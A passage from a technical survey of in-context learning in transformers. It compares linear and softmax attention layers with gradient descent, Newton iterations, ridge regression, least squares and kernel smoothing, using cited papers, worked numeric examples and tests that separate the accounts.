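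The weakest version of the claim that a network runs an algorithm is that their outputs match on some distribution of prompts. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, measure this with the average squared gap

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A(D)(x) - T(D)(x))^2\big]$$

where D is the set of examples, x the query input, A the algorithm and T the transformer.

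A stronger claim is that the network also computes the algorithm's intermediate quantities, such as an estimated slope, and uses them to reach its answer. Finding the slope in the network's vectors shows that the network computes it, but not that the network uses it.

The strongest claim is that the network gives the right answer wherever the algorithm does. The network is a learned algorithm in the full sense only if this claim holds, and no weaker claim predicts what happens out of distribution. A network can compute the same intermediate quantities as the algorithm on familiar problems and still fail on others, since a multiplication that works for familiar numbers may fail for large ones. Even the strongest claim guarantees little if the algorithm itself is right on only a narrow range of problems.

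### One attention layer as one gradient step

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest construction. It uses linear attention, which drops the softmax, so each example's weight is a dot product and can be negative. Each example enters as one vector containing its input and answer, (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query input enters as (x, 0).

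The small model is linear, with weight matrix W and squared error

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

One gradient step with learning rate η, which sets the size of the step, changes W by

$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (y_i - W x_i)\, x_i^\top$$

The layer does not need to store W. Adding ΔW to the model leaves the same errors as keeping the old model and subtracting ΔW xⱼ from each answer, so the layer can take the step by editing the answers:

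$$(x_j,\; y_j) \;\leftarrow\; (x_j,\; y_j - \Delta W x_j)$$

The query and key matrices keep each position's input x and drop its answer y, so the score between positions i and j is xᵢ · xⱼ. The value matrix turns example i into W xᵢ − yᵢ, the starting model's error on it. The layer sums these errors, weighted by their scores, and scales the sum by η/N. The result is −ΔW xⱼ, which the residual connection adds to yⱼ.

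If the starting model is W = 0, the answer slot of the query ends up holding the prediction with its sign reversed, and the output layer flips it back. The prediction after one layer is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

In the small case, with η = 1 and a query at x = 3, the weights on the answers −2, 0 and 2 are −1, 0 and 1, so the prediction is 4. A kernel smoother could not predict more than 2, the largest answer, because its weights are nonnegative and sum to 1.

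A second layer with the same weights repeats the procedure on the edited answers, which are now the errors that remain.

| Layers | Answer slots of the three examples | Implied slope | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.67, 0, 0.67 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 2 | −0.22, 0, 0.22 | 1.78 | 5.33 |
| 3 | −0.07, 0, 0.07 | 1.93 | 5.78 |

Each layer cuts the remaining error to a third. That factor depends on the learning rate and the inputs. If the examples lay on the same line but at inputs −2, 0 and 2, the first layer would predict 16 instead of 6, and each further layer would overshoot by more. A network can perform gradient descent exactly and still give very wrong answers, because the learning rate in its weights suits only inputs of a certain size.

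### What training finds in linear attention

Von Oswald and colleagues then tested whether training produces this construction. They trained a single linear attention layer on prompts that each contained 10 examples of a new linear function. The inputs had 10 dimensions, with values between −1 and 1. For comparison, they built a layer by hand and tuned only its learning rate.

On 10,000 new tasks, the trained and constructed layers made almost the same predictions. Their weights matched after a single rescaling, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss. These weight comparisons are much stronger evidence than matching outputs, because they show that the trained layer computes its answer in the same way as the constructed one.

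The trained layer and the constructed layer still matched when von Oswald and colleagues enlarged the inputs or the functions beyond the training range. As the inputs grew, both layers quickly got worse, at the same rate. So the trained layer is accurate wherever one step of gradient descent with that learning rate is accurate, which is a small range. They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had been trained for a single use. With unscaled updates the predictions diverged, but with each update scaled by 0.75 the error fell steadily for 50 repetitions, as it did for the constructed layer.

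Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that, for Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all directions, a single linear attention layer minimises its training loss by performing one step of gradient descent from zero. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, the mathematical study from the opening section, shows that an idealised form of training converges to this minimum.

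"Optimal" means optimal for that architecture. One gradient step from zero averages the products of inputs and answers and rescales the result. Garg and colleagues used such an average as a simple baseline, and their 12-layer transformer beat it easily. Mahankali and colleagues also show that the best layer still takes a linear-regression step when the answers come from random neural networks instead of linear functions. A single layer without the softmax can do little except add up products of inputs and answers, so the architecture largely determines the algorithm before training starts.

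Training does choose the step size, and it can choose a different one for each direction. This is preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix before taking the step. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, derived the best matrix for one layer. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance λᵢ, the best step size is

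$$\left(\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^{-1}$$

where n is the number of examples. Take two directions with variances of 100 and 1. With very many examples, the step along the low-variance direction should be 100 times as long, which compensates fully for the difference in spread. With 20 examples, the formula makes it only 18 times as long. The second term holds it back because a short prompt gives an unreliable estimate of the error in that direction.

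The variances in this formula are those of the training distribution. The matrix encodes them, and the layer doesn't estimate them from the prompt, so it uses the wrong step sizes when the prompt's inputs have different variances.

The proofs for deeper linear networks establish less. Ahn and colleagues show that L layers can perform L steps of preconditioned gradient descent. They also show that certain weights that do this are critical points of the training loss, where its gradient is zero, though such points need not be minima. In their experiments, training three-layer networks ended near such points, with a loss close to zero.

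In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, trained networks with two and five layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant that they call GD++ described the networks better. Besides editing the answers, each layer also transforms the inputs,

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_j$$

where the columns of X are the prompt's inputs. This shrinks directions in which the inputs vary a lot, so that later gradient steps make similar progress in every direction. Unlike Ahn and colleagues' single-layer matrix, X comes from the current prompt. The match was less good for five separately trained layers far outside the training range. For networks deeper than two layers, the experimenters also clipped all values to between −10 and 10, which limited how badly either method could fail.

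Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained networks mesa-optimizers, a term from AI safety for learned models that themselves optimise something. These networks minimise squared error on the examples in a prompt, which is very different from a goal an agent might pursue.

### From linear attention to softmax attention

Language models use softmax attention, but one softmax head could not match a gradient step in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments. The approximation exp(s) ≈ 1 + s, for small scores s, shows why. The s term is the dot product that the construction needs, but the 1 gives every example some weight regardless of its score, which adds an unweighted average of the values to the output.

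A second head can subtract that average. If the two heads have different score matrices M₁ and M₂ and opposite signs, then

$$(1 + x_i^\top M_1 x) - (1 + x_i^\top M_2 x) = x_i^\top (M_1 - M_2)\, x$$

and the constant disappears. Von Oswald and colleagues found this cancellation in the weights of a trained two-head layer. It came much closer to gradient descent than one head did, although a gap remained. The approximation is good only for small scores, so nothing here implies that a softmax layer behaves like a gradient step when its inputs become large.

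Normalisation also made the networks match gradient descent less closely on familiar inputs. But networks with normalisation did better than gradient descent on inputs much larger than those in training.

The prompt's format is another obstacle, because the construction needs each input and its answer in one vector, but an ordinary prompt puts them in separate tokens. A two-layer network can copy them into one vector in the first layer and take a gradient step in the second. When von Oswald and colleagues trained such a network, its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token just before the loss fell to the level of one gradient step. Training took about ten times as long, and it failed until they put a softmax in the first layer. The softmax therefore seems to help with copying, although it interferes with the gradient step.

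Researchers have since looked for versions of gradient descent that suit the softmax better. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, or gradient descent in a kernel's feature space.

### Which algorithm a standard transformer matches

Akyürek and colleagues trained ordinary softmax transformers on linear regression and compared their predictions with those of several textbook methods. Their main model had 16 layers and was trained on noiseless prompts of 40 examples in eight dimensions. The squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares, divided by the number of dimensions, was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Its predictions were less close to those of one gradient step or one pass of stochastic gradient descent (which takes the examples one at a time), and especially far from averages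 of the three nearest neighbours.

With fewer than eight examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. The transformer's predictions matched those of the shortest vector, the one that least squares software conventionally returns. This happened because the weights of the training functions came from a Gaussian centred on zero, which made shorter vectors more likely to be right.

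When the answers are noisy, the best method is no longer least squares but ridge regression, with a penalty on large weights equal to the noise variance divided by the variance of the true weights. Akyürek and colleagues tried five values of this ratio, and each time the transformer was closest to ridge regression with the correct penalty. At a ratio of 1/4, the average squared difference between its predictions and those of that method was 0.00003, compared with 0.0015 for least squares. The transformer therefore matches the best predictor for its data, which is least squares only when there is no noise. Either an algorithm or a table of good guesses about familiar functions could pass this test.

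The best-fitting method depended on depth. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though still not close to it. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more were closest to least squares. The claim that the transformer runs gradient descent therefore applies, at best, to a particular depth.

Akyürek and colleagues looked for intermediate quantities using probes, small models trained to predict a quantity from the network's internal vectors. In a four-dimensional version of the task, a probe could recover the summed products of inputs and answers at about layer 7, and the least squares weight vector at about layer 12. An algorithm would need to compute them in that order. The probes were not simply doing the regression themselves, because they did poorly on the input layer and recovered the summed products much less well from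 a network whose task always used the same weight vector.

This is good evidence that the network estimates a weight vector, but it hardly narrows down which algorithm it uses, because gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares all use the summed products. Nonlinear probes also did better than linear ones, whereas the constructions store these quantities in a form that a linear probe could read. A more decisive experiment would alter the encoded weight vector and check whether the prediction changes to match.

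### Progress from layer to layer

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared how quickly predictions improve across a transformer's layers with how quickly they improve across an algorithm's steps. They used Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer and training setup. They froze the trained network and fitted a new output layer at each depth to get predictions from every layer. For each layer, they then found how many steps of each algorithm gave errors closest to that layer's.

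One of the algorithms was iterative Newton, which improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX, where each row of X is an example's input:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y$$

In the small case, S = 2 and Xᵀy = 4, so M should approach 1/2. If M starts at 0.25, the predictions at x = 3 are 3, 4.5, 5.63 and 5.98. The relative error is squared at every step, going from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. Gradient descent instead multiplies the error by a fixed factor at each step, such as the factor of 1/3 in the earlier table.

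From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer of the transformer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the transformer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

The gap was clearest on ill-conditioned prompts, where the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. Fu and colleagues gave half the directions 100 times the variance of the rest and chose new directions at random for every prompt, so a fixed preconditioner could not help. The transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations, as it had on ordinary prompts, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps.

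This result rules out the possibility that the 12-layer network takes one plain gradient step per layer. It doesn't establish that the network runs Newton's method, and Fu and colleagues don't claim this. BFGS, another method that uses curvature, showed the same steady correspondence with the layers. GD++ also uses curvature, since it transforms the inputs with XXᵀ, so the disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues is smaller than it appears. Fu and colleagues mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent reaches similar speeds by approximating the inverse implicitly.

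They also prove that a transformer can perform k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers. With that construction, a 12-layer network would perform four iterations, whereas the trained network matched 21 iterations. The proof also omits the softmax and the mask that the trained model uses in its attention. It shows that a transformer can implement fast methods, but the trained network must be using a different method, or at least a more compact implementation.

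### What a transformer can represent

In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) went beyond least squares and constructed transformers that run ridge regression, logistic regression, gradient descent on small neural networks and the Lasso, a linear fit whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. The attention in these transformers uses a rectified linear function, which replaces negative scores with zero, instead of the softmax.

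The constructions come with explicit sizes. For ridge regression to within an error ε, the number of layers is

$$L = \left\lceil 2\kappa \log\frac{B_x B_w}{2\varepsilon} \right\rceil + 1$$

where Bₓ and B_w are bounds on the inputs and the weight vector, and κ measures how unevenly the inputs vary after allowing for the penalty. If the fraction inside the logarithm is 1,000, a perfectly even problem (κ = 1) takes 15 layers and a problem with κ = 10 takes 140. No layer needs more than three heads.

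The guarantee covers only prompts within the chosen bounds. Ridge regression has no such bounds, so even this hand-built network fails on some prompts that the algorithm handles correctly. Any fixed-depth network that approximates an iterative method has the same limitation, because some problems need more steps than the network has layers.

Bai and colleagues also construct transformers that choose between algorithms. One design fits several versions of ridge regression to part of the prompt, tests them on the remaining examples and uses the best. Another uses simple statistics of the prompt to choose between regression and classification.

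They then trained a transformer on prompts with two noise levels, 0.1 and 0.5. With 20 examples, it came close to the best possible error at both levels, which no single ridge penalty could do. Networks trained at one noise level did worse at the other. Bai and colleagues describe this as algorithm selection, which fits the behaviour, but a network that averaged the two answers, weighted by how likely each noise level was, would also do well on this test. The low error therefore does not show whether the trained network holds back examples for validation, as the constructed one does.

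These constructions show that a transformer can run a learning algorithm on new data despite its fixed weights and limited depth. Testing whether training finds such an algorithm requires examining trained weights, which match the constructions very closely in models with one linear attention layer and less closely in models with a few more layers.

### Gradient descent in pretrained language models

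The trained networks discussed so far all learned from prompts made of regression examples. A language model learns from text, without being trained specifically to fit functions. Dai, Sun and colleagues argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) that it nevertheless performs gradient descent on its own weights, rather than on a small model inside its vectors.

Their argument starts by dropping the softmax. The output of an attention head for a query vector q then splits into two parts:

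$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top\Big)\, q$$

Here W₀ is the contribution of the text without the examples, x′ᵢ are the vectors of the example tokens, and W_V and W_K are the value and key matrices. The sum has the form of a weight update, because gradient descent on a linear layer also adds products of two vectors to the weights. Dai and colleagues therefore call the value vectors "meta-gradients".

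The formula is correct, but it holds for every linear attention head, including one with random weights. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the values are the errors of a particular model under a particular loss. Dai and colleagues do not specify a loss whose gradients would be their value vectors, so the formula gives only an analogy between two sums, and their case for gradient descent depends on their experiments.

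"Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?" compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in two GPT models, of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text-classification datasets. Fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and used each example once, in the same order as in the prompt. Of the test items that fine-tuning corrected, in-context learning also got 86% right in the smaller model and 89% in the larger.

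These percentages partly reflect how accurate in-context learning was. On the film-review dataset SST-2, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in the prompt. In-context learning reproduced 91.8% of fine-tuning's corrections, about what its accuracy alone would suggest. On some other datasets, this overlap was well above the accuracy. But the 18.8-point gap on SST-2 means that fine-tuning and in-context learning did not produce equivalent outputs there.

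Dai and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the changes that the two methods made to the models' attention outputs. A similarity of 1 means the changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The averages were 0.19 and 0.23, compared with about 0 for random vectors.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with untrained models. An untrained model cannot learn from its prompt, so any similarity it shows must have another cause. The untrained models scored about as high as the trained one, or higher, on similarity of attention outputs in four of the five datasets compared.

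| Dataset | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| SST-5 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 |

These scores are lower than the original ones partly because Deutch and colleagues removed a step that scaled each vector to the same length before taking differences. That step creates false similarity. They show that with it, two unrelated random changes, each about 1.7 times as long as the original vector, would score 0.25, higher than either of Dai and colleagues' averages.

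On a second measure, the similarity of changes in attention weights, the trained model scored clearly higher on SST-5 and somewhat higher on SST-2 and Subj. There may therefore be a real resemblance to fine-tuning, but it is weak.

Deutch and colleagues also identify a mismatch in the flow of information. During a forward pass, a layer can depend only on earlier layers, whereas in fine-tuning its gradient passes back through all the later ones. They tried a variant of gradient descent that trains each layer to predict the next token by itself, so that no information flows backwards. This raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention weights, but both remained low.

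In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen (not the author of the sphere experiments), Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish the claim that some transformer weights perform gradient descent from the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. They object that studies of the first claim train networks on the same family of tasks used to test them, which text pretraining does not do.

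Some of their other arguments are weaker. They calculate that the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at the size of the language model LLaMA-7B, and find that the real matrices are much less sparse. But the zeros depend on the coordinates used for the vectors. Rotating the coordinates throughout the network would fill in the zeros without changing any prediction.

The order of the examples is a better test. Gradient descent that averages over all the examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's output probabilities changed when Shen and colleagues gave it eight examples in ten different orders. Stochastic gradient descent depends on order, and Dai and colleagues used it for fine-tuning, so order sensitivity alone does not refute them. Shen and colleagues therefore measured the order sensitivity of stochastic gradient descent as well. They also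 compared in-context learning with fine-tuning of the whole model or plausible parts of it, across several datasets and numbers of examples, and found that the two changed the model's output probabilities differently.

The evidence is therefore against the view that a language model's in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the model. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility that a language model fits a small model inside its vectors, as the regression networks do. The small model need not correspond to any weights that an experimenter could fine-tune, so it could exist even if every one of these comparisons failed. To test for it, researchers would first have to specify the small model and its loss, which is straightforward for points on a line but much harder for film reviews.

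## Where smoothing and gradient descent are the same computation, and what separates them

One step of gradient descent from zero weights already gives a sum of answers weighted by similarity, and this differs from a kernel smoother only by a division. To see why, write the kernel as a dot product, K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′), where φ turns an input into a longer list of features. (The Gaussian kernel has such a φ, though its list is infinitely long.) Take a model that is linear in those features, f(x) = w · φ(x), with error ½ Σ (yᵢ − w · φ(xᵢ))² on the examples. At w = 0 the gradient is −Σ yᵢ φ(xᵢ), so a step of size r sets w to r Σ yᵢ φ(xᵢ), and the prediction becomes

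$$f_1(x) = r \sum_i y_i\, K(x_i, x)$$

With the plain dot product as the kernel, the step gives the one-layer prediction in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. With the Gaussian kernel, it gives the Nadaraya–Watson smoother without normalizing the weights to sum to one. In the small case, with bandwidth 1 and r = 1, the step predicts 0.27 at x = 3. Dividing by the sum of the scores gives the smoother's prediction of 1.84.

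### More than one step

The two methods part at the second step, because gradient descent then works on the errors that remain. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, write the general step as

$$f_{\ell+1}(x) = f_\ell(x) + r \sum_i \big(y_i - f_\ell(x_i)\big)\, K(x_i, x)$$

They call this functional gradient descent because each step changes a whole function instead of a list of parameters. They prove that a transformer can take one such step per layer if its attention scores are the kernel K. As in the linear construction, the answer slots hold the remaining errors.

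The kernel also determines which functions the method learns well. Suppose the answers come from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at two inputs are correlated to the degree that K specifies. If the attention uses the same K and the steps are small enough, the predictions approach the best possible ones as layers are added. In experiments with inputs on a sphere, Cheng and colleagues generated answers from three such processes and trained a separate transformer for each combination of process and attention type. Excluding softmax, the attention that matched the process had the lowest error. In most settings the trained weights also moved close to the predicted construction, which is better evidence that the transformers learned it than matching outputs would be.

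Softmax attention fit the pattern less well. When the exponential kernel generated the answers, three softmax layers beat three exponential-kernel layers if the prompt had six or more examples. With six examples and at least five layers, the exponential kernel was better. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that softmax needs fewer steps but uses the data less efficiently.

### The softmax denominator as a step size

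If K is the exponential kernel, a softmax layer takes the same step as above but multiplies the sum by 1/Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x). In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) interpret this factor as a learning rate that adapts to the context. The factor gets smaller as more examples lie near the query.

The algebra is right, but the "learning rate" depends on the query as well as on the examples, whereas ordinary gradient descent uses one step size for the whole function. In the small case with the Gaussian kernel, the rate is 0.48 at x = 0.5, 6.8 at x = 3 and about 4 × 10¹⁷ at x = 10. It varies far less on the unit sphere, the setting Dragutinović and colleagues used, because no two points there are more than 2 apart. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a process closer to ordinary optimisation, in which each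 softmax layer updates a stored parameter vector by the gradient of a loss divided by that loss.

Dragutinović and colleagues trained a single softmax layer to classify points on a sphere in five dimensions. Each prompt had 100 labelled examples in five classes, and each point belonged to the class of the nearest of five hidden prototypes. On each prompt, the trained layer's predictions closely matched those of one adaptive kernel step. But the formula for that step is a Nadaraya–Watson vote over the labels, multiplied by a constant and converted into probabilities, so the match is equally good evidence for smoothing.

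They also removed the parts of the method one at a time. A kernel step with one fixed learning rate was about as accurate as the full softmax layer but had a higher loss, because it was less confident on easy prompts. Keeping the adaptive rate but fixing the kernel at a poor bandwidth helped little. On this task, the bandwidth mattered most for accuracy, and the softmax denominator mostly affected confidence.

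Some training runs ended with a different strategy, called elimination. The layer attended most to the examples farthest from the query and gave their labels negative weights, which grew in magnitude with distance. So even a single softmax head can learn something other than smoothing.

### When an average equals a gradient step

With a very long prompt, a softmax average can equal a gradient step without any change to the softmax formula. Suppose the prompt contains infinitely many examples of y = 2x with inputs from a standard Gaussian, and a head scores each example by the product of its input and the query u, at temperature 1. The weighted average of the inputs is then exactly u, so the head outputs 2u, which is 6 at u = 3.

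Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, prove a general version for inputs with an elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian with correlated dimensions. As the prompt grows, the head's output converges to a multiple of the covariance between answers and inputs, applied to the query. One gradient step from zero on the average loss points in the same direction. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) reports the same convergence in experiments on Gaussian inputs, though linear attention still outperformed softmax by a shrinking margin.

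The head has not extrapolated here, because an infinite Gaussian sample includes inputs beyond 3, and the dot product gives them more weight because their keys are long. Among 20 examples, the largest input is typically about 1.9, which caps the output near 3.7. Like a single gradient step, the head also doesn't divide by the variance of the inputs, so it outputs 24 instead of 6 when their standard deviation is 2. Xu and Fang stack heads so that later layers correct this error.

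### Least squares as a weighted sum

Calling a prediction a weighted sum of the answers doesn't make it a smoother, since least squares has that form too. For a line through the origin,

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_i \frac{x\, x_i}{\sum_j x_j^2}\; y_i$$

In the small case, the weights at x = 3 are −1.5, 0 and 1.5, and the prediction is 6. (The weights of −1.17, 0.33 and 1.83 given earlier belong to a line with a free intercept, which also predicts 6.)

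Gradient descent approaches these weights in stages. With steps of size 0.25 on the summed error, the first step gives weights of −0.75, 0 and 0.75 and a prediction of 3. That leaves errors of −1, 0 and 1 on the examples. The second step fits those errors and raises the prediction to 4.5, and the third raises it to 5.25.

Gradient descent thus turns a similarity-weighted sum into a least squares fit by correcting errors. The kernel determines how far the fit extends beyond the examples, since the same correction gives very different results with a Gaussian kernel.

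| Method | x = 0.5 | x = 3 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian-kernel step, r = 1 | 1.12 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Gaussian-kernel steps until no error remains | 1.29 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Gaussian smoother | 0.53 | 1.84 | 2.00 |
| Gaussian smoother, repeatedly applied to its own errors | 1.08 | 3.71 | 4.03 |
| Least squares | 1 | 6 | 20 |

Without the division, the fully corrected Gaussian method reproduces every example, and its weights at x = 3 are 0.07, −0.17 and 0.23. Although one weight is negative, the prediction is only 0.31 because the kernel assigns a distant query almost no similarity to any example. With the division, as in a stack of softmax layers, repeatedly smoothing the errors and adding the result back raises the prediction from 1.84 to 2.77, then 3.23, and eventually 3.71. The final value is well above the largest answer in the prompt, but the curve still flattens out. Negative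 weights and predictions outside the range of the answers indicate error correction, but they do not establish that the method has found the line.

### Methods in between

Kernel ridge regression connects a single kernel step with full correction. Its prediction is

$$\hat{y}(x) = k(x)^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y$$

where k(x) lists the similarities between the query and the examples, K holds those among the examples themselves, and λ is the penalty. When λ is very large, the inverse is close to 1/λ and the formula reduces to one gradient step of size 1/λ. When λ is zero, the errors on the examples vanish, provided K has an inverse. In the small case with the dot-product kernel, the prediction at x = 3 is 12/(2 + λ). Penalties of 2, 2/3 and 2/7 give 3, 4.5 and 5.25, the same as one, two and three gradient steps. An experimenter who saw only those predictions could not tell a penalised fit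 from an unfinished one.

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, place these methods in one framework, in which an attention layer fits a function from keys to values using the current prompt and then evaluates it at the query. Three choices define the layer: how much it weights each example, which functions it can fit, and how it fits them. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) uses the same framework and describes softmax attention as a kernel smoother.

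| Layer | Weight on each example in the fit | Function | Fitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Equal | Linear | One gradient step from zero |
| DeltaNet | One example at a time | Linear | One gradient step per example |
| MesaNet | Equal | Linear, with a ridge penalty | Exact solution |
| Softmax attention | Similarity to the query | Constant | Exact solution |
| Local linear attention | Similarity to the query | Linear | Exact solution |

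Softmax attention can be written as an exact regression, because its output is a weighted average, which is the constant c that minimises Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − c)². Smoothing is therefore a regression algorithm, so "smoother or algorithm" is too coarse a question at the prompt level. It is better to ask whether the network fits a constant near the query or a function with a slope.

Wang and colleagues compared several of these layers, with no trained parameters, on a 64-dimensional time series whose behaviour changed a quarter of the way through. Linear attention did worst because it ignores correlations among the keys. Least squares with equal weights still had a high error after the change because it couldn't discount the old data. Softmax attention adapted quickly, and a local linear version adapted even better.

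Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, develop that local version into a practical layer. For each query q it fits b + W(k − q) to the keys k, with more weight on keys near the query and a ridge penalty on the slope W, and it returns b. The result has two parts:

$$\hat{b} = \sum_j s_j\,(v_j - W k_j) + W q$$

where the vⱼ are the values and the sⱼ are ordinary smoothing weights. The layer smooths whatever the local line misses and then adds the line's own prediction. In the small case, with Gaussian weights and no penalty, the total weights at x = 3 are −0.11, −1.77 and 2.89, and the prediction is 6.

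That success depends on keeping the penalty very small. A penalty of 0.01 lowers the prediction to 4.07, and 0.1 lowers it to 2.27. The Gaussian weights are all tiny so far from the examples, so even a small penalty outweighs the evidence for a slope and moves the prediction towards the smoother's 1.84.

Zuo and colleagues prove that fitting local lines gives lower average error than smoothing when the function is steep at the edge of the data. This average covers only the region containing the data, so the theorem does not apply to queries outside it. In their experiments, sequences of 1,024 points switched from one linear rule to another, with each rule's inputs in a separate region. MesaNet did best before the first switch, when one line fitted all the points, and local linear attention did best afterwards. Softmax attention did not improve with more examples of the current rule.

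*Parallax* (Zuo, Pai and colleagues, 2026) adapts the layer for language models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. These models predicted text better than softmax models when trained with the optimiser Muon, and about equally well with the more common AdamW. For stability, *Parallax* replaces the exact slope calculation with a learned one and drops the factor that strengthens the correction near the edge of the keys. The gains in language modelling are therefore weak evidence about whether edge correction helps.

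The choice between averaging and fitting also arises outside transformers. Craig, Chatterjee and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction*, point out that the same attention weights can feed either an average or a fitted model. One of their comparisons, which predicts changes in US consumption from 188 quarters of data, includes a random forest, which in effect averages the answers of adaptively chosen neighbours, and a local linear forest, which fits a line using forest weights. The baseline is a single global linear model. With the first half of the data used for training, the random forest's squared error was 64% below the baseline's and the local linear forest's was 4% above it. With 90% used for training, the random forest's error was 45% above the baseline's and the local linear forest's was 46% below it. This reversal suggests that fitting a slope is not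 always the safer choice on later data, though the last comparison rests on only about 19 quarters.

A trained transformer can also resemble a local fit without computing one. In *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026), a 12-layer network's error changed with the number of examples in much the same way as a local polynomial fit's, but was lower throughout.

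### Tests that separate the accounts

A useful test changes the prompt so that the candidate methods' predictions change by different amounts. The first row of the table is the small case unchanged, and each of the other four rows changes one thing about it. The numbers are for the exact methods, which trained transformers match only in part.

| Prompt and query | Gaussian smoother, h = 1 | One linear step, size 0.25 | Least squares through the origin |
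|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples, x = 3 | 1.84 | 3 | 6 |
| Original examples, x = 30 | 2.00 | 30 | 60 |
| Every answer tripled, x = 3 | 5.52 | 9 | 18 |
| 5 added to every answer, x = 3 | 6.84 | 3 | 6 |
| Example at x = 1 repeated ten times, x = 3 | 1.98 | 16.5 | 6 |

A prediction above 2 on the original examples rules out smoothing of the raw answers. It does not show that the transformer is computing least squares, because a single gradient descent step on a linear model also predicts outside the range of those answers, as does a smoother applied to its own errors. A prediction inside the range is even weaker evidence, because a line fitted with a heavy penalty can also stay inside it.

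Testing the query at several distances gives more information than testing it at one distant point. Between x = 3 and x = 30, the predictions of both linear methods grow tenfold, while the smoother's barely change. The error-correcting smoother passes the range test with 3.71 but fails this one because its predictions level off near 4. The test needs several distances and a check that the predictions are also right among the examples. Otherwise, a head that only enlarges its output could be mistaken for a line-fitter at one well-chosen point.

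Tripling the answers yᵢ triples the predictions of smoothing, least squares, gradient descent from zero after any number of steps, kernel ridge regression with a fixed penalty, and local linear attention. This is because each method's prediction has the form Σ aᵢ(x) yᵢ, where the weights aᵢ(x) don't depend on the answers.

Adding 5 to all the answers is a slightly more useful test. A smoother's weights add up to one, so its prediction rises by exactly 5. In this example, the weights of a line through the origin add up to zero, so its prediction stays at 6. But a line with a free intercept would predict 11, which is also a rise of 5, so this result is compatible with either smoothing or least squares.

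Redundant or correlated inputs best distinguish one gradient step from a full fit. Ten copies of the same example raise the single step's prediction from 3 to 16.5, while least squares stays at 6 because it corrects for the repetition. The smoother goes wrong at a different point, x = 0, where the copies raise its prediction from 0 to 1.42.

Correlated features have the same effect without any copies. Suppose the rule is y = x₁, and the prompt gives the answer 2 at (2, 1) and the answer 1 at (1, 2). Least squares recovers the weights (1, 0) and predicts 0 at (0, 1). One gradient step gives weights in the ratio 5 to 4 whatever the step size, so the irrelevant feature gets almost as much weight as the relevant one. A smoother must predict a value between 1 and 2.

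The correlations should change from prompt to prompt. If they were always the same in training, a network could store the correction in its weights, as the preconditioned layers of Ahn and colleagues do, and pass the test without computing anything about the current prompt. Fu and colleagues' ill-conditioned prompts meet this requirement because they had new directions each time.

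## Regression tests outside the training distribution

In 2022, Garg and colleagues ran several tests of this kind on their 12-layer network for 20-dimensional regression. On prompts from the training distribution, the network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

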